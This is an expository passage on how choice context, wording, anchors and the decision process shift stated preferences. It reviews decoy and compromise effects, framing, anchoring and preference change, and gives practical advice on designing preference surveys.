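The compromise effect was large, with products' shares averaging 17.5 points higher when they were in the middle than when they were not. One calculator's share was 26% at the end of the range and 48% in the middle. Simonson also asked students about two batteries, one lasting 12 hours and the other lasting 14 hours but more likely to corrode. The 14-hour battery had a share of 43%. Its share rose to 60% when the students also saw a 16-hour battery marked as unavailable, and fell to 34% when they saw an unavailable 10-hour battery instead. The third battery can't have taken customers from either of the others, because nobody could choose it.

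*Choice in Context* (Simonson and Tversky, 1992) reported 22 further experiments, many with pictures and descriptions from a shop catalogue. One group split evenly between a camera at $170 and one at $240. When another group could also choose one at $470, 22% chose the $170 camera, 57% the $240 one and 21% the $470 one. Simonson and Tversky attributed this to extremeness aversion. If people compare the options with each other, and disadvantages count for more than equal advantages, the middle option does well because it has no large disadvantage.

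With some products, the aversion applied to only one end of the range. When people chose between a $40 cassette player and a $150 one, the two were about equally popular. When a $65 player was added, 9% chose the cheapest and 43% the most expensive. People seemed to dislike having the lowest quality more than paying the highest price. Adding a mid-priced option to a survey may therefore make people look more willing to pay for quality.

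### The relative-advantage model

In 1993, Tversky and Simonson turned these ideas into a formula. The value of an option x depends on its own attributes and on how it compares with each of the other options in the set S:

V(x, S) = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + θ × [sum of R(x, y) over every other option y in S]

R(x, y) = adv(x, y) / (adv(x, y) + dis(x, y))

The first part is the usual weighted sum, except that the weights can also depend on options the person saw earlier. θ sets how much comparisons matter, and if it is zero, the other options shown have no effect. The term adv(x, y) is the value of x's advantages over y. The term dis(x, y) is the value of y's advantages over x, which the model inflates, more so for large disadvantages than small ones. R is 1 when x beats y outright and 0 when y beats x outright.

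The flats example uses an invented θ of 2 and an invented rule that a disadvantage of t counts as t + t². A's extra 20 square metres are an advantage of 1 over B, and its extra 20 minutes are a disadvantage of 1, which counts as 2. R(A, B) is therefore 1/(1 + 2), or 1/3, and R(B, A) is the same. When people see only A and B, the comparison doesn't favour either.

With the decoy present, A beats C outright, so R(A, C) = 1. B has a commute 30 minutes shorter than C's, an advantage of 1.5, but it is 10 square metres smaller, a disadvantage of 0.5 that counts as 0.75. R(B, C) is 1.5/2.25, or 2/3. The totals are:

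- V(A) = 1 + 2 × (1/3 + 1) = 3.67
- V(B) = 1 + 2 × (1/3 + 2/3) = 3
- V(C) = 0 + 2 × (0 + 0.12) = 0.24

The logit formula turns these values into shares of 65%, 33% and 2%, as in the table. C loses nearly every comparison, but by a wider margin to A than to B.

When the extreme flat D is shown instead, A's trade-offs with both neighbours are small, and R is 1/3 for both. B and D differ by 40 square metres and 40 minutes. Each has a disadvantage of 2 against the other, which counts as 6, so R is only 2/8. A ends up with 37% and the others with about 31% each, a weaker compromise effect than the one in the table.

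The model predicts the similarity effect poorly. A and E differ so little that each has a high R against the other (0.48), while B gets only about 1/3 against either of them. The predicted shares are 37% for A, 36% for E and 27% for B, so B loses nearly half its share when a near-copy of its rival is added. Producing the similarity effect would require correlated errors or a different kind of model, such as decision field theory, which models how a preference forms over time.

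### When attraction fails to appear

By 2014, dozens of studies had reported attraction effects. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) pointed out that nearly all of these studies described the products entirely in numbers. They ran 38 studies of their own, varying how people learned about the options. When people saw only numbers, four studies out of five found a significant attraction effect. When a picture or verbal description accompanied the numbers, two out of five did. None of the other 27 studies found one, and most of those let people taste, touch or look at something.

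In the cleanest comparison, people chose between two bets, a 73% chance of $12 and a 28% chance of $33. Some were also offered a decoy, a 28% chance of $30. When the chances were written as numbers, the decoy raised the share choosing the $33 bet from 21% to 37%. When the chances were shown on a shaded wheel, the share was 34% without the decoy and 35% with it. People read the wheels accurately, estimating the 73% chance at 71% on average, so misreading can't explain the difference.

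Sometimes adding a decoy seemed to reduce the share of the similar but better option, which Frederick and colleagues call a repulsion effect. After people tasted cherry and grape drinks, adding a half-strength grape drink lowered the share of the normal grape drink from 53% to 39%, although this narrowly missed statistical significance. They found a similar result with pictures of television screens, but it did not recur when they repeated the study with about 4,000 web users. The attraction effect did recur in the groups that saw numbers.

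Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn reached a similar conclusion in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (2014). They tried to produce the effect 91 times, across 23 product classes, and found it reliably in 11 of those attempts, far fewer than expected if the effect were general. Pictures and meaningful verbal descriptions again made the effect smaller.

Huber, Payne and Puto replied in the same year that the effect occurs only under certain conditions. People must be nearly indifferent between the target and the competitor and must care about both attributes to a similar degree. The decoy must not be too unattractive, and people must easily see that the target beats it. They wrote that the effect of an undesired decoy "will be muted" if someone already has a clear preference (quoted in Crosetto and Gaudeul, 2016). This plausibly explains some of the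 failures. For example, one study asked people to choose between *Rocky* and *The Terminator*, and many of them probably already knew which film they liked better.

This answer is weaker for the study with the bets. Without a decoy, the people who saw wheels were more evenly divided than those who saw figures, so there is no sign that they had firmer preferences. Their choices suggest that a decoy helps its target only if people compare exact amounts. Research on charts is consistent with this. *The Attraction Effect in Information Visualization* (Aviz, 2016) describes three online experiments. Two found good evidence of attraction when the options were points on a scatterplot, where people can see the size of each difference. The third was inconclusive.

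In a 2021 review, *The Elusiveness of Context Effects in Decision Making*, Mikhail Spektor, Sudeep Bhatia and Sebastian Gluth sorted the conflicting results by how concretely people see the attributes, how the options are arranged and how long people deliberate. In perceptual tasks, such as judging which rectangle is largest, moving the options out of a straight row can turn attraction into repulsion. A researcher who finds no effect in one layout therefore can't assume there will be none in another.

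The critics' results give shopkeepers reason to doubt that decoys will increase sales. They are less reassuring for people who run preference surveys, because a typical survey presents unfamiliar options as a table of numbers, and the attraction effect has been most reliable in that format. The kidney surveys fit this description closely. Their participants often have no firm preference to protect them from the effect, and they could easily spot a dominated patient if the screen showed three patients instead of two.

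### Pairs or larger sets

Showing only two options at a time prevents all three effects within a pair, because each effect needs a third option. But participants may remember earlier pairs, and these may affect their later choices. Simonson and Tversky first asked people to choose between computers that differed in memory and price. For half of them, extra memory cost $4 a kilobyte, and for the other half, 50 cents. Everyone then chose from the same new pairs, in which it cost $2. People who had seen expensive memory chose the computer with more memory 52% of the time, compared with 18% for those who had seen cheap memory.

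These people may reasonably have concluded that $2 was a good or a bad price. That does not explain the results of a second experiment, in which people chose between gifts made up of cash and coupons for books or CDs. Those who had first seen pairs in which an extra coupon cost $5 in cash later chose the gift with more cash 73% of the time, compared with 47% for those who had seen pairs in which it cost $15. In other experiments, a single earlier pair was enough to shift later choices.

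In a survey with 60 pairs, the early pairs become this kind of background for the later ones. If the first ten pairs in a kidney survey offer many years of life for each year of waiting given up, an ordinary rate may look poor in the eleventh. Researchers should mix high and low rates from the start and draw a new random order for each participant. The early pairs can still affect the later ones, but they won't push everyone in the same direction.

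*Pairwise Beats All-at-Once* (Das, 2026) makes a different argument for pairs. A shopper who values coffee at 8, juice at 7 and tea at 6 may overlook the coffee when all three are on the screen. If she first compares coffee with tea and then the winner with juice, she will see the coffee and choose it. This is a theoretical model, and it assumes that the shopper already has fixed values. Eliminating the loser of each pair also gives the best option more chances to lose. If she picks the better drink 90% of the time in each pair, the coffee survives both rounds only 81% of the time. Asking about every pair, or a balanced selection of them, is safer than dropping an option after one loss.

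Larger sets have advantages too. A choice from three options shows that one beats the other two, so each answer gives more information than a choice from a pair. Larger sets are also the right format for predicting what people will choose from a real shelf or menu. Shoppers will see the top-of-the-range camera next to the other two, and a forecast should include its effect on their choices. For such a forecast, the set in the survey should match the real one, including the layout and how the options are described.

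To learn how people trade one attribute against another, the researcher should use either pairs or larger sets whose makeup varies. Across the larger sets, each option should appear about equally often with each of the others, and should be at an end of the range as often as in the middle. Simonson's calculator study shows how to vary an option's position. He arranged five models in order and showed one group the first three, another the middle three and another the last three, so a model could be in the middle for one group and at an end for another. The first and last of the five are never in the middle, so the researcher should extend the range beyond the options that matter.

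Researchers often include an option that is clearly worse than another to check that people are paying attention. In a set of three, that option may act as a decoy, so the check should go in a separate pair. Researchers should also remove unavailable options from the screen, because they can shift choices between the others, as Simonson found with batteries.

Balance removes the average push towards any one option, but the options shown together still affect each answer. Someone who answers 12 questions may by chance see A in the middle four times and B only once, so a model of that person's preferences can be wrong even if the group average is right.

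### Finding a context effect in finished data

The simplest test is to compare an option's share in a small set with its share in a larger set that includes the same options. If the share is higher in the larger set by more than chance would explain, the data violate regularity. Each person should be randomly assigned to see only one of the sets. Huber and colleagues instead asked 93 students to choose again after two weeks, without the decoys. The targets' share was 53%, compared with 56% when the decoys were present. The researchers suspected that many students had repeated their earlier answers, which would hide part of the effect.

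Many studies compare a set containing A, B and A's decoy with a set containing A, B and B's decoy, and have no group that saw only A and B. Castillo notes that researchers have used the name "attraction effect" for two different findings, only one of which violates regularity. Comparing two sets of three can't test regularity directly, but fixed rankings would still limit how far the shares can move. Someone with a fixed ranking who picks A in the first set ranks A above B, so if she doesn't pick A in the second set, she must pick B's decoy. A's share can therefore be higher in the first set by no more than the share of B's decoy in the second. In Simonson's beer data, the $1.90 beer had a 43% share with its own decoy and 19% with its rival's. That gap of 24 points exceeds the limit of about 4 points set by the share who chose the rival's decoy.

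Compromise effects often show up only in relative shares, meaning how the people who did not choose the third option divided between the other two. Of those who chose one of the two cheaper cameras in the set of three, 57/(57 + 22), or 72%, took the $240 one, compared with 50% when there was no third camera. Relative shares can also change while everyone keeps a fixed ranking, because if people's tastes differ, a new option can draw more customers from one existing option than from the other. The direction of the change helps to separate the two explanations. With fixed rankings, the $470 camera should have reduced the share of the $240 one most, since the two are closest in price and quality, but it reduced the share of the $170 one instead.

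With many different sets, it is easier to add context terms to the logit model. Simonson gave each product a 1 if it dominated another in its set and a 0 otherwise, and estimated a weight for this alongside the product's ordinary value. Among students who did not expect to justify their choices, the weight was 1.17. Since exp(1.17) is about 3.2, dominating a decoy roughly tripled a product's odds against an equally good rival. In a separate model, being in the middle had a weight of 0.63, which nearly doubled the odds. Without these terms, the estimated effects of price or quality might have included some of the effect of context.

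For data from pairs, the equivalent term is the rate of exchange in the pairs the person saw earlier. None of these tests works if the context never varied. If A always appeared with its decoy, or every participant saw the same pairs in the same order, the researcher cannot tell from the data whether people liked A in general or only in that context. The researcher then has to collect new answers, for instance by showing A and B alone to a new group.

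## Choosing the wording and the starting numbers

Two surveys that offer the same options and ask for the same kind of answer can get different results if they word the question differently or mention a different number first. The best-known example of a wording effect comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked 152 students to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease that would probably kill 600 people. Programme A would save 200 of them. Programme B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most of the students (72%) chose A.

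Another 155 students read the same story, but with the outcomes given as deaths. Under Programme C, 400 people would die. Under Programme D, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose C, although it is the same programme as A, with 200 people living and 400 dying. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians. They used the word "frame" for how a person pictures the options, outcomes and odds, and such changes in preference are known as framing effects.

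They explained it with prospect theory, their model of choice under risk. In this model, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further life saved or lost matters less than the one before. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the value of a number of lives is its square root, with a minus sign for deaths, and that people weight values by the stated odds. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth 14.1, while a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth a third of 24.5, or 8.2, so people prefer the certain option. If they count deaths instead, 400 certain deaths have a value of −20 and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths has a value of −16.3, so they prefer the gamble.

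*Investigating variation in replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) tested 13 psychological effects on 6,344 people in 36 samples, and the disease problem was among the ten that replicated consistently. The psychologist David Mandel suspected that the effect arises from how people interpret the numbers. They may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400, in which case A really is better than C. *Exactly* (Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson, 2013), a post on the blog Data Colada, tested this objection and concluded that the effect survives precise wording.

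Framing effects also occur in questions that don't involve risk. In a 1941 study that Klein and colleagues also replicated, 62% of Americans said no when asked whether their country should allow speeches against democracy, but only 46% said yes when asked whether it should forbid them.

A researcher can also change the frame by splitting one decision into two. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two choices at once. One was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000. The other was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people (73%) chose the sure gain and the risky loss, which together amount to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two options they turned down amount to a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better either way. When another 86 people saw the combined bets, all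 of them chose the better one.

### An arbitrary number and orderly prices

A number in a question can similarly influence the price people say they would pay, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard, two wines and a box of Belgian chocolates. The students first said whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then stated the most they would pay for it. Either answer could lead to a real purchase.

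Students with numbers in the top fifth offered $56 on average for the keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Depending on the product, students with above-median numbers offered 57% to 107% more than the rest. Yet more than 95% of students priced the keyboard above a trackball, and the better wine above the ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues call this coherent arbitrariness, because an arbitrary number influences the first price a person states and her later prices are consistent with that one.

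They suggest people start with a range of acceptable prices. Someone might be willing to pay anything from $5 to $30 for an ordinary wine and from $10 to $50 for a better one. If she happens to say yes to $25 for the ordinary wine, she has set a precedent and will then price the better wine above $25.

This makes arbitrary prices hard to detect. Suppose a city asks a resident what she would pay each month for quieter nights. The first question is whether she would pay €4 for one quiet night a week in one version of the survey, and €12 in the other. The prices below are invented.

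| Quiet nights a week | Her price if the survey starts at €4 | Her price if it starts at €12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | €5 | €10 |
| 2 | €8 | €16 |
| 4 | €14 | €28 |

In both columns, she pays more for more quiet, the second night adds less than the first, and four nights are worth 2.8 times as much as one. Both columns fit the same formula:

P(q) = a × f(q)

Here f(q) is how much q quiet nights are worth compared with one night, and a is the price of one night. The city can learn something about f from her answers, but a depends on the survey. If noise barriers would provide four quiet nights at a cost of €20 per household, the city would build them after one survey but not after the other. Checking either column for consistency would not reveal that the decision depends on the survey.

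This pattern is clearest in experiments that used an unpleasant noise, so that people knew exactly what they were pricing. Ariely and colleagues played 132 people, mostly students, a 30-second high-pitched scream. They asked one group whether they would listen again for 10 cents, asked another the same question about 50 cents, and asked a third neither question. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept for 10, 30 and 60 seconds of the noise, three times each. The average price was 40 cents after the 10-cent question, 60 cents after the 50-cent question and 44 cents after neither. All three groups wanted more for longer noises, and their prices rose with length in about the same proportions. The gap between the groups did not close over the nine rounds.

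Trading didn't remove the effect of the starting number either. When 53 students bid against each other for the chance to earn money by listening to noises, bids within each group became more alike, but groups whose starting number was $1 earned 59 cents per noise on average, compared with 8 cents for groups whose starting number was 10 cents.

The first thing people price can also affect the prices they give afterwards. In a version with ten times the stakes, people asked for an average of $5.16 to listen to a ten-minute noise when they priced it first, but $7.15 when they had already priced two shorter ones. They seem to have started from a similar sum whatever the length of the first noise, then raised it for longer noises or lowered it for shorter ones.

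After pricing the noise, the participants in this version ranked it among ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus or having a blood test. Their social security numbers had influenced their prices but had no detectable influence on these rankings. People may therefore know fairly well how unpleasant a noise is without knowing how many dollars that is worth. Arbitrary numbers also affected a choice that did not involve money. Another 59 people had to choose between drinking a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade and listening to the noise. Those whose first question mentioned one minute of noise would later put up with 82 seconds on average to avoid the drink, compared with 162 seconds for those whose first question mentioned three minutes. In both cases, the arbitrary numbers changed how much of one thing people would trade for another, which is what many surveys try to measure.

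Economists often test the prices people give for public goods by checking whether they would pay more for more of the good. Ariely and colleagues cite a study in which people would pay about as much to clean one polluted lake in Ontario as to clean all of them. Surveys pass this test more easily if the same person prices both amounts. When Shane Frederick and Baruch Fischhoff asked about small and large quantities of groceries such as toilet paper and tuna, the difference in price was 2.5 times as large when each person priced both quantities as when separate groups priced one each. A person who prices both can make her second answer fit her first, so separate groups are the stricter test.

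### Weaker results with plainly random numbers

Later studies have mostly found smaller effects on prices. In 2014, Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the noise experiment with 116 people. Those who saw the high number asked for about 29% more than those who saw the low one, compared with about 50% more in the original. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) notes that anchoring is robust in classic tasks, where people estimate quantities, but that studies of preferences have had inconsistent results.

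*Anchoring in Economics*, a meta-analysis by Li, Maniadis and Sedikides of 53 studies of buying and selling prices, found that starting numbers had a moderate effect, smaller than early studies reported. The effect was larger when the number was not random, and paying people for their answers made no discernible difference. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis by Schley and Weingarten, covers judgments of every kind. It found that answers given after high and low numbers differed by 0.825 standard deviations on average, a large effect. But its preprint, *50 Years of Anchoring*, reports that the effect was smaller or absent when the numbers were random or when people knew more about the subject.

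Whether people know the number is random seems to matter a great deal. In an experiment in Amsterdam, 316 people rolled a ten-sided die twice to produce a price between €0 and €9.90. They said whether they would sell a bottle of wine for that price, then named the lowest price they would accept. Those with high rolls asked for €6.07 on average and those with low rolls for €5.79, a difference that could easily be chance. The sample was large enough to detect a fairly modest effect. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Maniadis had also found no effect in four tests with plainly random numbers in 2012.

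When a professor asks participants to compare their social security number with the price of a keyboard, they may not be sure that the number is irrelevant. In a 1999 study by Gretchen Chapman and Eric Johnson, about a third of participants said they had thought the number was informative. This casts doubt on the idea that any number people see first will influence their valuations. Starting numbers can still bias survey answers, because respondents have good reason to think that the numbers in most surveys mean something.

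### Wording, defaults and ranges as information

The psychologists Craig McKenzie and Shlomi Sher have developed this point into a general reply to the research on framing. A listener can learn different things from two logically equivalent descriptions, because speakers don't choose between them at random. McKenzie and Sher call this information leakage. A respondent with no settled preference may sensibly use that information to construct one.

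McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson tested both halves of the idea in 2003. They asked some people to describe a four-ounce cup holding two ounces of water. These speakers tended to call it half full if it had been empty before and half empty if it had been full. Other people, who heard only the description, tended to infer from "half empty" that the cup had been full. Speakers behaved similarly when they could describe a medical treatment by how many patients survive or how many die.

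How much a listener learns depends on how much speakers' wording differs between the two situations. Suppose speakers say "half empty" 70% of the time when the cup used to be full and 30% of the time when it used to be empty, and both histories are equally likely. By Bayes' rule, a listener who hears "half empty" should put the chance that the cup used to be full at 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3) = 70%. Similarly, if doctors tend to mention survival when a treatment does better than the usual one, "75% survive" is better news than "25% die".

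Respondents can also draw information from the range of answers offered. In a 1985 study by Norbert Schwarz and colleagues, people reported how much television they watched each day. The answers on one scale ranged from half an hour or less to more than two and a half hours. On the other scale, the lowest answer was two and a half hours or less. More people reported watching for over two and a half hours on the second scale, probably because they assumed the middle of the scale was typical. Klein and colleagues replicated this result. People can also read a default, the option that applies if they do nothing, as a recommendation. McKenzie and two colleagues found this in 2006 for organ donation and retirement saving.

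This account explains why people ignore a number they have just rolled themselves but pay attention to one a researcher gives them. It explains less well why people sometimes use numbers they know to be random. In a 1974 experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. People who saw a higher number gave higher estimates. However, that was a question of fact, and the evidence that plainly random numbers change preferences is much weaker.

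One of Ariely and colleagues' experiments also counts against the account. They played 44 students three different noises, and mentioned a sum before the students named their price for each one. The sums were 10, 50 and then 90 cents for one group, and the reverse for the other. For the third noise, students who had started with 10 cents asked for 45 cents on average, although they had just read "90 cents". Those who had started with 90 cents asked for 63. If the students had simply been collecting information, both groups should have asked for the same amount on average, since they had seen the same three sums.

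Some framing effects also leave little for a listener to infer. Tversky and Kahneman offered one group a choice between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45, and 42% chose the $30 bet. Another group played a game with a 75% chance of ending at once with nothing. Those who got past this stage would receive either a sure $30 or an 80% chance of $45, but they had to choose before the game began. The overall odds and prizes were the same as in the first group, yet 74% chose the $30. One participant in ten played for real money, and participants watched the draws from a bag. It's hard to see what they could have inferred about the value of $30 from the second description. They more probably ignored the first stage and treated the $30 as certain.

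### Writing the questions

A researcher should pretest at least two equivalent wordings, each on a random part of a pilot sample. Asking the same people both ways is a weaker test, because they may notice the equivalence and make their answers agree. A dozen people per wording would usually be enough to detect a gap as large as the one in the disease problem, but an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 60% requires nearly 400 per wording.

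If the wordings give different results, the survey can state both sides, for instance that 200 people will live and 400 will die. This avoids favouring one reference point, but it doesn't prove the new answer is the true one. A report should still give the results for the other wordings. The survey should also present choices with joint consequences as one combined choice, as the $10 mistake shows.

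For prices, the safest starting number is none. If the format needs one, as when an interviewer asks whether people would pay a certain sum, the researcher should draw it at random for each person, record it and fit a line to the answers:

stated price = c + b × starting number

If b is close to zero, the starting number made little difference. For the keyboard, b was about 0.5, assuming that the students' digits were evenly spread, so each extra dollar in the starting number added about 50 cents to the price. Randomising the starting number reveals this effect but doesn't remove it. If b is 0.5 and the researcher draws numbers from €0 to €100 instead of €0 to €50, the average starting number rises by €25 and the average price by about €12.50. The report should then rely on the order of the prices, or on ratios between them, rather than their level. Researchers should also vary the order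 in which people price the options, since the first price can act as a starting point for the others.

Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, drew on more than 50,000 estimates and found that existing measures can't reliably identify suggestible respondents. Researchers therefore can't rely on these measures to decide whose answers to correct.

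Telling respondents what the numbers are for is more promising. If a computer picked the amount at random, researchers should say so and add that it is unrelated to the programme's cost. Letting respondents draw the number themselves, as in Amsterdam, is more convincing. Researchers should also explain if a range covers what most households pay now or a default follows a medical guideline. At the end of a pilot, they can ask respondents what they thought the numbers meant. If a third of them took a random amount as a hint about the price, researchers should rewrite the explanation before the main survey.

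## How preferences change while a person decides

A person comparing two flats may lean one way and then the other before she decides. Psychologists have modelled this wavering, and their models predict when her choice will depend on what she thought about first. Other researchers have asked whether choosing changes what she likes afterwards.

### Attention moves and a preference builds up

Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend proposed decision field theory in 1993. In this model, a person thinks about one attribute at a time and keeps a running total for each option. Whenever she compares the options on an attribute, the better one gains and the worse one loses. She stops when one total reaches a threshold, and chooses that option. For two flats, A and B, the total for A changes like this at each step:

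P_A(t+1) = s × P_A(t) − c × P_B(t) + V_A(t+1)

P_A(t) is A's total after t steps, and s is the share of it that she carries over to the next step. The term c × P_B(t) makes the options compete, because a higher total for B lowers A's next total. V_A is A's momentary advantage, which is its value on the attribute she is thinking about minus the average value of both flats on that attribute.

In the earlier example, flat A is larger and flat B has the shorter commute. On size, A is worth 3 and B is worth 2, so A's advantage is +0.5 and B's is −0.5. On the commute, the signs are reversed. Suppose s is 0.8, c is 0.1, and she thinks about size twice and then about the commute.

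| Step | Attribute | Calculation for A | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Size | 0.8 × 0 − 0.1 × 0 + 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 2 | Size | 0.8 × 0.50 − 0.1 × (−0.50) + 0.5 | 0.95 | −0.95 |
| 3 | Commute | 0.8 × 0.95 − 0.1 × (−0.95) − 0.5 | 0.36 | −0.36 |

If her threshold is 0.9, she chooses A after the second step. If it is 1.5, she keeps thinking, and another look at the commute would put B slightly ahead. If she had started with two looks at the commute, she would have chosen B at the lower threshold, even though her values are the same in all these cases.

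A random utility model adds an unexplained error to each option's value. Here the error comes from shifts in attention. The share of time she spends thinking about an attribute works like its weight. If she thinks about size 60% of the time, A gains 0.1 per step on average, so she will usually, but not always, choose A. People in a hurry set a low threshold, which makes their answers depend more on whatever they happen to consider first.

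The model can also produce the three context effects. More similar options compete more strongly. A decoy that is worse than A in every respect soon has a negative total, and subtracting this negative number raises its rivals' totals. If the decoy's total is −1, and c is 0.2 between the decoy and A but 0.02 between the decoy and B, A gains 0.2 at each step and B gains 0.02. These gains take time to build up, so the attraction and compromise effects should be weaker under time pressure, and experiments have found that they are. The similarity effect instead arises because flat A and its near-copy both do well when she thinks about size and split her choices, while B has no such rival when she thinks about the commute.

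### Attributes shift to fit the choice

In decision field theory, the value a person places on a square metre stays the same while she chooses a flat. In another account, called constraint satisfaction, that value changes as she decides, because her opinion of the attributes and her preference among the flats affect each other. If she leans slightly towards flat A, which is larger but has a longer commute, space starts to seem more valuable and a long commute less of a nuisance, which strengthens the lean. The process ends when one flat is far enough ahead for her to choose it with confidence.

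Dan Simon, Daniel Krawczyk and Keith Holyoak tested this in 2004 with imaginary job offers. *The Transience of Constructed Preferences* (Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues, 2007) used the same method with 28 students. While "waiting" for offers, the students rated features such as a cubicle or a 35-minute commute, and how much weight they would give to office, commute, salary and holidays. They then received two offers. One had a private office and a short commute, but a slightly below-average salary and little holiday. The other had a better salary and more holiday, but a worse office and commute. The students chose an offer and rated everything again.

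Before the offers came, they gave an average weight of 5.7 out of 8 both to the attributes that would favour the offer they later chose and to those that would count against it. After they chose, the average weight of the attributes against their choice fell to 4.6. The average for those in its favour rose to 5.9, an increase that could easily be chance. In a second experiment, 82 students also chose between two jobs that differed in location, promotion, training and whether old friends worked there. A score for how far their ratings favoured the chosen job, on a scale from −5 to +5, rose from 0.84 to 1.56. Simon and colleagues call such changes coherence shifts.

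Most students already leaned towards the job they would choose, and these shifts strengthened that preference. In several earlier experiments that Simon and colleagues cite, most of the shift happened before people chose, so it was not simply an attempt to justify a choice afterwards.

One weakness is that the questions after the choice named the company, while the first set did not. So a student might mind a cubicle less at a company that pays well, without changing her view of cubicles in general. Simon and colleagues reply that this would hardly explain why all the attributes moved in the predicted direction.

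### The order of reasons

Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan proposed query theory in 2007 to explain why people ask more for a mug they own than others would give up to get one. In the usual experiment, some people receive a mug they can sell, and others choose between the mug and various sums of money. Sellers typically ask for at least twice the amount that choosers would accept instead of the mug. The common explanation is that giving up the mug feels like a loss.

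According to query theory, people work out a value by asking themselves a series of questions, and answering the first makes it harder to think of answers to the next. Someone selling a mug first asks herself why she should keep it, and then thinks of fewer reasons to prefer the money. Someone who doesn't own the mug thinks about the money first.

Johnson and colleagues asked people to list their thoughts while they decided. Sellers and choosers had different thoughts in a different order, and these thoughts predicted their prices. When the researchers told both groups to list their reasons in the opposite of their usual order, the gap between their prices disappeared. Changing the order also produced a similar gap among people who did not own the item. Loss aversion alone does not predict either result, because the order of the reasons doesn't change what people own or stand to lose.

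The three accounts are compatible. Attention may determine which reasons a person considers, early reasons may crowd out later ones, and the emerging favourite may then change how much each reason counts. But the accounts suggest different precautions. If early reasons matter most, a researcher should vary which attribute comes first on the screen. If ratings shift towards the favourite, she should also consider when to collect them.

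### Whether choosing changes what people like

In 1956, the psychologist Jack Brehm asked women to rate household appliances, let them choose one of two to keep, and asked them to rate the appliances again. They rated the chosen appliance higher than before and the rejected one lower. Psychologists call this the spreading of alternatives. They have commonly explained it as a way of reducing cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having given up something one liked about equally well (Lee and Holyoak, 2023).

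Hundreds of people took part in experiments of this kind over the next half century. Then the economist Keith Chen and the psychologist Jane Risen pointed out in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that the ratings would spread apart even if nobody's preferences changed. They made only two main assumptions: ratings contain some error, and people tend to choose what they like.

Suppose a woman's true ratings of two posters are 6 and 7 on a ten-point scale and never change. Each rating she gives is equally likely to be one point too low, exactly right or one point too high. A researcher wants to give her a difficult choice, so he picks these two posters because she rated them the same. She must have rated both 6 or both 7, which are equally likely, so the average first rating is 6.5 for each poster. She then chooses the poster she truly prefers 80% of the time. Her second ratings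 average 6 and 7, as they would have without any choice.

- When she picks the better poster (80%), the chosen one rises by 0.5 and the rejected one falls by 0.5, a spread of +1.
- When she picks the other one (20%), the chosen one falls by 0.5 and the rejected one rises by 0.5, a spread of −1.

The average spread is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6 points. The researcher would conclude that choosing changed her taste, but her choice only showed which of the two tied ratings had been too low. If she had chosen by tossing a coin, the average would be zero.

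The same reasoning applies to an experiment by Louisa Egan, Laurie Santos and Paul Bloom. Four-year-olds chose between two stickers they seemed to like equally, then between the rejected sticker and a third one. They took the rejected sticker 37% of the time. Egan, Santos and Bloom compared this with 50% and concluded that rejecting a sticker made children like it less. Chen and Risen point out that if a child picks sticker A over sticker B, her ranking of the three must be ABC, ACB or CAB. B beats C in only one of these, so a child with fixed tastes would take B about a third of the time.

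Experiments have often found that ratings spread less after easy choices than after hard ones, as dissonance theory predicts. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013) found the same pattern in simulated people with fixed tastes. This can happen because when someone chooses a poster she rated 9 over one she rated 3, her choice adds almost no new information about her tastes.

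In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, Alós-Ferrer and Shi show that Chen and Risen's theorem is incorrect as stated, though a limited version holds. The practical problem remains, because the spread also appears in experiments where choice cannot have caused it.

### Separating the effect of choice from the error

Chen and Risen used such an experiment as a control. They had 80 students rank 15 art prints twice and choose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. One group chose before the second ranking and the other chose after it. In the second group, any spread must come from error in the rankings, since the students had not yet chosen when they ranked the prints. The effect of choosing is therefore the spread in the first group minus the spread in the second. If these were 0.9 and 0.6 points in the poster example, choosing would account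 for only 0.3.

In this first study, the students who chose earlier did not show reliably more spread. After Chen and Risen made the choice more important to people, the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. *Neural correlates of cognitive dissonance and choice-induced preference change* (2010) reports that, with a control of this kind, choosing affected both people's ratings and activity in the striatum, a brain region involved in reward.

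Another solution is to make sure the choice cannot reflect a preference. Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010), in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, told people they would choose between holiday destinations shown too briefly to read. In fact, the screen showed strings of meaningless letters for two milliseconds. People later gave higher ratings to the destinations they believed they had chosen, but not to destinations a computer had chosen for them.

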